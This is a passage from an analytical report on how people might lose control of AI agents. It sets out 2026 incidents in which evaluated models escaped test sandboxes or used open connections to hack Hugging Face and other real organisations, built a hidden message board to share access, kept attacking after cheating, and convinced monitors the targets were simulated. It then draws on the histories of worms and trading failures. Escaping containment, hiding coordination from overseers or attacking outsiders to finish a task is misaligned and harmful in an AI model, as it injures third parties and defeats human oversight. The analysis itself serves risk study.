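Within weeks of the second study, several organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real targets during testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had all been testing how well models could hack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a later assessment by Anthropic, and the AISI technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

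| Tester | When it happened | When the tester recognised it | Delay | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internet access from 26 May; break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July | 19 July, though one team saw early signs in late May | 54 days from first internet access; 8 from the break-in | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | Models entered three organisations' systems |
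| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | About seven months | A model broke into third parties' systems |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | About three days | The attempts failed, with no known harm |

In OpenAI's case, the agents found weaknesses in their test environment and used them to reach the internet. They were looking for answers to the test and searched for them at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

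People had several chances to stop this, and their decisions closely fit the STPA categories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an alert reached on-call staff on 27 June, but they decided that the test could continue. This was a missing control action. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed off some of the agents' access and, as a side effect, wiped a message board that the agents had improvised to share discoveries. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet, so the intervention had ended too soon. OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, after the break-in had happened. Feedback also failed, because the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board, although another team had seen activity on it in late May.

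Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. Its correction in early July did not last, which fits the ordinary meaning of losing control. But its staff could still end the runs once they understood what was happening, and the reported damage is far below Apollo's threshold for bounded loss of control.

Anthropic's models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which involved an outside testing company called Irregular, had left them connected, so they did not have to break out. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used one victim's credentials to get further into that victim's systems. An internal research model broke into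 a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached before its July statement had not noticed anything.

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's breakdown, quoted by Cyber Daily, Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts do not by themselves give each model's rate of misbehaviour. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, though the activity had begun three days earlier.

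Meta also disclosed a case in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the same article, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people were lumping different failures together. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) supports his objection, because it describes an escape, whereas Anthropic had described an open connection.

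### The dispute over the cause

It would be rash to dismiss these incidents as marketing, although AI companies may welcome such stories because they advertise how powerful their models are. OpenAI's first statement (2026) gives this suspicion some support, since it referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. But publicity cannot explain the break-in itself. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. AISI, which has no model to sell, then had a similar problem. A bank or an arms maker should still be wary of how a supplier describes an incident, and ask for the logs.

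Anthropic first attributed the incidents to badly set up tests. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and attributes all four to the supplier, because the same partner had built every test. The models also ran without some of the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold.

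This explanation is only partly reassuring. A bank's agent would normally run with more safeguards than a model in a hacking test, and nobody would have told it to attack anything. But filters that block hacking may not catch a harmful payment, because it looks like any other payment. Banks and arms plants also run their own tests. If a practice version of a payment system has a forgotten connection to the real one, an exercise can move real money. A simulated production line with a live link to the machines is just as dangerous. Operators should check for these connections themselves, since neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection in their test.

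Other critics blame weak security at the AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the software enclosures used for such tests are "notoriously insecure". She previously audited nuclear plant systems, which often have no physical connection to the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. AISI's monitoring could not track tests in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

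Outsiders have only partly examined OpenAI's supervision. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in late May and the alert in June, when staff might have prevented the incident.

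If poor security was the main cause, an arms plant could avoid much of the danger by keeping its agents on a network with no outside connection. A bank cannot do that with a payment agent, because the agent has to send money elsewhere. An ordinary bank also might not have done better than OpenAI, which had skilled security staff and received a warning.

A model can also pursue its assigned task too far. According to IT Brief UK, AISI gave this explanation for its own case, in which the agent tried routes that included deception. OpenAI has more detailed evidence from a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also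 check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check methods, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

Anthropic moved towards this view in early September. It withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original incident, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and classes both as misalignment.

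That fits the definition used here, because nobody intended the models to seek a solution regardless of the harm to outsiders. But it falls well short of a plan to escape human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's findings are more troubling, because some of its agents drifted from their own tasks and began to gather access for the group. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* accuses OpenAI of wrongly treating all this as a mostly prosaic problem.

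The obvious danger for a bank or an arms plant is that an AI agent is given a task it cannot complete. A payment agent told to reconcile two ledgers that cannot be reconciled might invent an entry. A production agent with a quota it cannot meet might loosen a tolerance on a fuse. Both agents need a way to report that the task cannot be done, and the people who set the task have to accept that answer. OpenAI is now training its models to stop in such cases. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model attacked outsiders after it was unable to abort its task.

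Anthropic found in tests that monitors reviewing a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A bank that judged its payment agent by the agent's own explanations could make the same mistake, so it should also compare each payment with an independent record of what it owes.

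## How fast harm spreads: the comparison with computer worms and faulty updates

The damage a misbehaving agent does depends on what it can reach and how long it keeps going. By Carlucci and colleagues' definition, people have lost control of an AI system when they cannot constrain, audit, reverse or halt its changes in time to prevent serious harm. A bank with a working off switch could therefore still lose control if its staff reach the switch too late.

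No catastrophic loss of control of an AI system has happened yet, so nobody knows from experience how quickly people would have to respond to stop one. The usual substitute is evidence from older software that spread or failed faster than people could react, especially computer worms. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can send working copies of itself to other machines. A virus, by contrast, has to attach itself to another program.

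### The Morris worm

In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor security was on the internet. He wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld his conviction, traces the failure to how the worm handled duplicate copies. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris made the worm check whether each machine already had a copy. But he feared that administrators would set their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

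Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a machine was already infected. If other copies checked an infected machine 70 times in an hour, for example, it would gain about ten more copies. Spafford's analysis of the code describes the fault slightly differently, with one copy in seven never checking for others. In both accounts, machines filled up with copies until they crashed.

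The worm started at about 5 pm on 2 November. Stanford found it four hours later, and staff at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after 10 pm. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, when the whole internet had little more than 60,000.

Morris tried to stop the worm by contacting a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am with brief instructions for killing it. By then the worm had overloaded the network so badly that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. Berkeley sent out a patch before 6 am, but some administrators had disconnected their machines for safety and could not receive it. The patch also closed only one of the worm's routes. Purdue University found patched machines infected again that afternoon,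 although people at Berkeley and MIT had known for 12 hours that the patch was not enough.

Most sites were clear of the worm after two days. GAO found that it had apparently caused no permanent damage, and the Second Circuit put the cost at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. The worm had reached an Army research laboratory before midnight, but the Defense Communications Agency did not cut the mail links between the research and military networks until 11:30 the next morning. Classified systems were on physically separate networks.

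Morris knew what was wrong and how to fix it, but his warning failed because it had to travel over the network that his worm had clogged. A bank's order to stop a payment agent could fail in the same way if it has to wait in a queue that the agent is filling.

### Slammer and the arithmetic of doubling

People had hours to respond to the Morris worm, but only a couple of minutes to respond to Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003. Slammer exploited a fault in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had issued a patch about six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

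Slammer spread fast because it was tiny and did not wait for replies. The worm was 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet. An infected machine sent this packet to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without checking whether it arrived. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before it could attack.

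A simple formula describes the early growth of a worm:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Here N0 is the number of infected machines at the start, N(t) is the number after time t, and d is the doubling time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), an earlier analysis by the same team, reports a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 1,024 after ten doublings, which take about 85 seconds. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, so the same growth took more than six hours.

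The worm's doubling time depends on how often it tries to spread and how common its targets are. Early on, an infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second. At least 75,000 of about 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so roughly one packet in 57,000 would reach one. Each infected machine would therefore infect another about every 14 seconds. Since newly infected machines start sending packets at once, the number infected should double in about ten seconds, which is close to what Moore and colleagues measured. A worm that made a hundred times fewer attempts, or had a hundred times fewer targets, would take about a hundred times longer to double.

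Exponential growth can't last. After three minutes, the formula gives 2.4 million infected machines, far more than the number that were vulnerable. As the worm spreads, more of its packets go to machines that it has already infected. The logistic formula allows for this:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

K is the number of machines the worm can infect. When N is small, this formula gives almost the same results as the first one, but growth slows as N approaches K. With K at 75,000 and one machine infected at the start, 90 per cent of the targets would be infected after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm probably took longer, because its copies also shared limited bandwidth on the same connections. After about three minutes, they were sending 55 million packets a second across the internet.

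Many sites began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, but this did nothing to limit the number of infections because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. They also noted that Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm. A bank would have the same problem with its payment agent, because the agent's bad payments leave by the same route as its good ones.

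The Slammer worm disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network, interfered with an emergency call centre near Seattle and caused airlines to cancel flights. It did this by flooding networks with traffic, though it carried no destructive instructions.

The first formula applies only to harm that multiplies. The hypothetical payment agent does harm at a steady rate of $18 million a minute. If staff stop it after five minutes instead of ten, they halve the loss, from $180 million to $90 million. With a worm that doubles every minute, the same improvement cuts the number of infected machines from 1,024 to 32. A faster response therefore prevents a larger share of the harm when the harm spreads. But the agent does $18 million of damage in its first minute, when the worm has infected only two machines.

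### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms in 2017 did far more damage than Slammer, although neither spread as quickly across the whole internet. Both used EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it.

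WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin to restore them, and scanned for other computers to infect. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the National Audit Office later reported an estimate that 19,000 appointments had been cancelled.

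Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, accidentally stopped most of the spread after about seven hours. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered the address to track infections, without realising that the worm was written to shut down if it received a reply. This acted on every new infection at once, which administrators working machine by machine could not have done, but it did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted.

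NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file their taxes. Once inside a company, it collected login details from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could infect a fully patched machine if an administrator's login worked there. It also displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

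Nobody found a way to shut NotPetya down everywhere, and it stopped once it had run through the networks it could reach. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It rebuilt its user accounts from a copy in Ghana that survived because a power cut had taken it offline. The US and British governments blamed the Russian armed forces for the attack. The main target was Ukraine, but the worm also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, so its makers either could not confine it or did not try hard to.

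NotPetya resembles a rogue AI agent more closely than Slammer does, because it arrived through a channel its victims trusted and much of what it did afterwards looked like the work of an administrator. An AI agent installed by the bank itself would start with both advantages.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update. Its software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. The update contained a rule that referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check should have caught the mismatch but was itself faulty.

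CrowdStrike's distribution system delivered the same faulty file to every machine that was online, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so the fault affected more than 100,000 machines a minute on average. The incident has no doubling time because there was no attacker and no computer infected another.

Seventy-eight minutes was fairly quick for a human decision, but most of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to fetch the corrected file. Staff had to visit many of them and delete the faulty file by hand. It took about ten days to bring 99 per cent of the affected software back online. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to one per cent of its customers first, it might have limited the damage to tens of thousands of machines. It has since adopted staged releases.

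| Incident | Cause | Speed | Estimated cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Its author's mistake about copying | Reportedly up to 6,000 machines within hours | $200 to over $53,000 per site | University experts found fixes; most sites were clean in two days |
| Slammer, 2003 | An unknown author | At least 75,000 machines, most within ten minutes | About $1 billion | It ran out of targets; administrators then blocked and patched |
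| WannaCry, 2017 | Attackers, whom the US and UK linked to North Korea | Over 200,000 machines, many in the first seven hours | About $4 billion | A researcher set off its hidden shut-off |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Attackers, whom the US and UK linked to Russia's armed forces | Whole company networks, some within minutes | About $10 billion | It ran out of networks; companies rebuilt |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone | The company withdrew the file; staff repaired machines by hand |

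The cost figures are rough estimates. The NotPetya figure comes from the White House, and the CrowdStrike figure from the insurer Parametrix, which counted only Fortune 500 companies and left out Microsoft. On Apollo Research's severity scale, where 62 marks the start of bounded loss of control, NotPetya would score 68 and the CrowdStrike update 66. Software with no intelligence has therefore already done damage comparable to that of a national emergency. None of these incidents came near the top of the severity scale, and in every case people eventually repaired most of what had broken.

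### The argument from analogy

Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* gives the popular version of the argument. It compares future AI disasters in power grids, factories and military installations to the Morris worm and the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to drive down share prices within minutes. The concern is how quickly the AI would do damage, more than how powerful it is. The article dates from an earlier period of AI and put such a disaster several decades away.

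A more careful version appears in Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure by researchers at Australia's national science agency. They point out that operators built their defences on the assumption that decisions happen at a human pace. AI systems can make decisions at machine speed, use tools and adapt to feedback. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

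1. Software has already spread or failed faster than its makers and defenders could respond.
2. AI agents also act at machine speed, and unlike worms they can adapt.
3. Operators of an agent that goes wrong may therefore have no time to intervene.

The first premise is true of all five incidents, at least for the early damage. But these incidents are famous partly because they were so fast. Many other worms and faulty updates fizzled out, and they are rarely used as examples. Defenders also had more time than the speed of the attacks suggests. Companies had about six months to install the patch against Slammer and two months to install the one against WannaCry. They could not respond fast enough once the attacks began, but many could have prevented infection by installing the patches beforehand.

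The second premise combines fast spread with adaptation, but adapting slows the spread. Slammer was fast because it did not wait for replies from the machines it targeted, while Code Red, which did, took more than 200 times as long to double the number of infected machines. An agent that adapts has to act, read the result and run a large model to choose its next step. This can take seconds or minutes, so the agent cannot do it thousands of times a second.

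An AI agent could, however, adapt slowly and then act quickly. A payment agent might spend a week finding out which transfers escape review, then write a short program that sends thousands of them in a minute. The operator would have a week to notice the testing, but no time to react once the transfers began. The operator might still miss the testing. OpenAI's agents first got out onto the internet 54 days before the company recognised what had happened, so lack of time was not the main problem in that case.

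Thapa and colleagues propose that infrastructure operators should judge a system partly by the delay between detection and containment. This delay is worth measuring, but it can make an operator look better than it is because it excludes the time before detection. A bank that contains every fault within five minutes of detecting it would look excellent even if it took three weeks to detect one. Operators should measure response time from the first harmful action.

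### Copies, targets and access

A large AI model would take much longer to copy than a worm like Slammer. If the model's files took up 500 gigabytes, which is a plausible size, sending them over the 100-megabit connection of a good server in 2003 would take about 11 hours, while Slammer's packet would take 32 millionths of a second. A modern data centre with a connection a hundred times faster could send the model in about seven minutes, but the copy would then need a machine with enough specialised processors to run it. Few machines have them, and their owners are likely to notice if somebody else is using them.

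In the growth formula, a model that copied itself would have a long doubling time and a small K, so defenders would have a much better chance than they had against Slammer. Researchers have begun to test in the laboratory whether models can copy themselves, but even a model that succeeded every time would face these limits.

An agent could avoid the problem by copying only a small program that uses a stolen account to send questions to the model over the internet. This program could spread almost as easily as an ordinary worm, but every copy would depend on the company that hosts the model, which could shut off the account. Hutchins found WannaCry's single point of failure by accident, whereas an AI provider would know about this one from the start. The agent might also write and release an ordinary worm. No provider could switch that off, but the worm would have no model to help it get past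 obstacles.

Worms also relied on many machines having the same fault. The Morris worm attacked the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours, according to Spafford, and failed every time because none of the machines there were vulnerable. Payment systems and production lines vary more than copies of a database program do, so an attack that works on one bank may not work on the next. An agent could study the second bank's system and work out a new attack, but that would again take time, and the bank's staff might notice.

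Shared suppliers reduce this protection. Thapa and colleagues warn that a fault in a model, a cloud service or an update can affect many otherwise unconnected organisations. The CrowdStrike update is a better precedent for this than any worm. If 50 banks used the same model for their payment agents, a bad update could change the behaviour of all 50 banks' agents on the same morning, without having to copy itself or break into any system. The supplier might be able to restore the old version just as quickly, since a misbehaving agent, unlike a crashed computer, may still be able to receive an update. Restoring it would not reverse the payments the agents had already made.

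A failure can also spread through information that several systems share. Thapa and colleagues imagine an attacker who corrupts a document that an electricity company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible change to the grid, and a tired operator approves it because it looks routine. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems and delays the diagnosis. In this hypothetical case, the failure does not need to spread quickly to cause harm, and human approval does not prevent the first harmful step.

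The comparison with worms is weakest where an agent already has wide access, because it doesn't need to spread. Slammer had to infect 75,000 machines to disrupt a few cash machines and airlines. One agent in the treasury of a large bank might do more harm without leaving its server. The faulty software that nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 is a closer precedent because it already had authority to trade. In a weapons plant, speed may not matter. The program Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges quietly over months, and an agent could alter fuse settings just as slowly and quietly.

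Because an AI agent can adapt, its operator may also have to respond several times, and each round gives the agent more time to do harm. Slammer had only one way in, so once administrators had blocked it, the worm could not get around the block. The Morris worm had several, which is why the first patch failed, but they were all on a fixed list that experts could find by reading its code. Nobody can read such a list for an AI agent. When OpenAI's security team closed off some of its agents' access in July 2026, the agents were back on the internet within days.

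The argument's conclusion is too broad. It holds when an agent already has the access to do irreversible harm in seconds and only a person can stop it. An agent that first has to find a way around its limits, or copy itself to other machines, would give its operator hours or days to respond. For a bank or an arms plant, the access it gives an agent on the first day probably matters more than how fast the agent could spread afterwards.

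### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 many security specialists thought attackers with AI tools were about to outpace everyone else. They were alarmed by two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by some 70 per cent of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run commands on a web server without a password.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, turned the bugs into working attacks and told the PHP Foundation. The fixes came out on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. Mass activity started shortly after the fixes came out.

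A day later, there had been millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency judged the flaws harder to exploit than expected, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Banks in Japan had still gone offline, presumably as a precaution, so their customers lost access to services whether or not attackers could have broken in.

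By 26 October, one research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses, and the attempts were becoming more frequent. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers. The researcher who ran the decoys had deliberately made them easy to attack, so these successes showed that the method worked but not that it would work widely. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its earlier claim that the flaws were behind an attack on a European government agency.

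Later reports are less consistent. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, but the extent was still unclear on 27 October, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) appeared on 4 November under a headline about an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same route of attack. By 3 December the debate had moved on to whether the industry had overreacted, which *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses.

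The evidence is not good enough to conclude that AI did little to speed up the attackers. The attacks may have failed because the flaws were difficult to exploit, because administrators patched quickly, or because the most capable people kept their methods private. The security company Trail of Bits had reportedly built an attack that worked against servers with ordinary settings, but had not published it. If criminals had obtained it in the first week, the outcome might have been much worse.

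The episode is still a reason for caution about the argument from analogy. Attackers had automated tools, a flaw shared by a huge number of similar machines and strong reasons to hurry, yet they did not produce another Slammer in the first nine days. But the defenders had a patch, worldwide publicity and attackers who started outside their systems. A bank whose own payment agent went wrong would probably have none of these advantages.

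## AI systems in finance

If a bank's AI payment agent went wrong, the bank would depend on controls already in its own systems and in the markets and payment networks it uses. Finance has more of these controls than most industries because fast trading software has been losing firms money for decades. But the designers of these controls had ordinary trading programs in mind, and an AI agent may have much wider permissions.

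### Advice and authority

An AI system gives advice if a person has to act on its output before it takes effect, and has authority if its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. The same model can be used either way, as the examples in the table show.

| Area | AI as adviser | AI with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Suggests which shares to sell | Sends the orders to an exchange |
| Payments | Marks a payment as suspicious | Blocks, releases or sends the payment |
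| Credit | Gives a loan officer a score | Approves the loan and pays it out |
| Bank operations | Drafts a correction to a ledger | Makes the correction |

A bank can move from the middle column to the right-hand column by changing a business rule, without altering the model. The number of firms that use AI is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

The best overview of current use is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities. According to the report, banks are rapidly building AI into fraud detection, credit risk and internal controls, but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions, partly because they cannot always explain a model's output. Large trading firms use AI in algorithmic and high-frequency trading, and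 payment companies use it mostly to check customers' identity and behaviour. Some institutions that settle trades are exploring using AI for settlement and reconciliation.

Trading programs have long placed orders without human approval, because no person could review orders that a firm sends within milliseconds. Most of these programs are narrow and cannot open an account, write to a supplier or change their own software, as an AI agent with the right tools might. Financial firms are now starting to adopt such agents. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that 52 per cent of financial respondents to a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance said they had adopted agentic AI, including 29 per cent that were only running pilots. *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026) reports that the share of firms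 in Dubai's financial centre that use AI of any kind rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent. The local regulator is also building agents into its own operations.

Neither survey figure shows how many agents can move money without approval. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to the Philippine broadcaster GMA Network. This suggests that the board expected agents to make smaller transactions without approval.

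### How one firm's agent could run away

Suppose a trading firm tells an AI agent to sell $200 million of bonds by the end of the day, in orders of up to $1 million each. The failure might then develop as follows:

1. A fault in the firm's records makes completed sales look as if they never happened.
2. The agent sells the bonds again. Every order is within its limit, so nothing blocks it.
3. The firm now owes bonds that it does not have. Its risk screen takes figures from the same faulty records and shows nothing unusual.
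4. Staff notice strange prices and look for the cause. Their first fix may be the wrong one.
5. They stop the agent, but the firm still has to buy back the bonds, perhaps at a much higher price.
6. If it cannot afford to, it defaults, and the firms that were relying on its payments have losses of their own.

Steps 1 to 5 closely resemble what happened at Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the failure in an order of October 2013. Knight was preparing its order-routing software for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and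 had since moved the code that detected when Power Peg had filled an order.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began processing customers' orders. It could not detect that it had filled them, so it kept trading. Knight's router received only 212 of these orders but made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

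From about 8 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders.

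Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and Knight could have survived on its own. Instead, it needed a $400 million rescue from investors and soon merged with a competitor. This estimate is rough because the loss did not build up evenly. The mistaken fix sped it up, and part of it came from getting rid of the shares afterwards, so the loss in the first five minutes may well have been smaller.

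Power Peg was not AI in any modern sense, but the operator of an AI agent could have the same trouble as Knight's staff, who had a way to stop the software but did not know what to stop. The main difference is that an AI agent might resist being stopped by looking for another route to the market when somebody closes one. Power Peg could not do this, but OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026. Unlike Power Peg, an AI agent might also have read the 97 emails and raised the alarm before the market opened.

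Knight is also a precedent for a contained failure, because no other large firm failed with it. Its loss scores 59 on Apollo Research's scale, just below the threshold for bounded loss of control. At the same rate, the loss would have taken about two and a quarter hours to reach $1.4 billion. Step 6 requires a firm bigger or more central than Knight, or one whose failure leaves others unable to pay. The imaginary bank, whose agent could send $18 million a minute, is more dangerous in this respect because other banks are waiting for its money.

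Evidence that AI agents might start down this path is still limited. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026 includes a case study from a large life insurer. In the insurer's tests, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

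### How many firms' agents could react alike

A market can also fail even when no firm has done anything unusual. If many firms' agents use the same model, data or supplier, they may all sell at once, and each sale pushes the price down for the rest.

Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares and has borrowed $90 million of that, so its own capital is $10 million. Its leverage, meaning assets divided by capital, is 10. If share prices fall by 2 per cent, the shares are worth $98 million and the fund's capital shrinks to $8 million. To bring its leverage back to 10, the fund can hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $18 million. In general:

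sale = A × f × (L − 1)

Here A is the value of the fund's assets, f is the fall in price as a fraction, and L is the fund's target leverage. With leverage of 2, the same fall would force a sale of only $2 million. If 50 funds like the first one follow the same rule, they have to sell $900 million in total. Those sales may push prices down again, which would force another round of sales.

None of this requires AI, and funds have sold this way in many past crises. Shared AI models could add to the problem by leading funds to buy the same assets. They might also make the funds sell within the same minute instead of over several days, which gives buyers less time to appear.

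Shared data can have the same effect. In April 2013 attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1 per cent within minutes, then recovered when the agency denied the report. Some of the sales came from programs that read the news automatically.

The best-documented case of trading programs reacting to one another is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, published a joint report on it that September. At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

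High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the number of real buyers had not increased. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

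At 2:45:28 pm the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares, where many firms' programs had paused automatically because prices were moving strangely. With fewer firms trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm.

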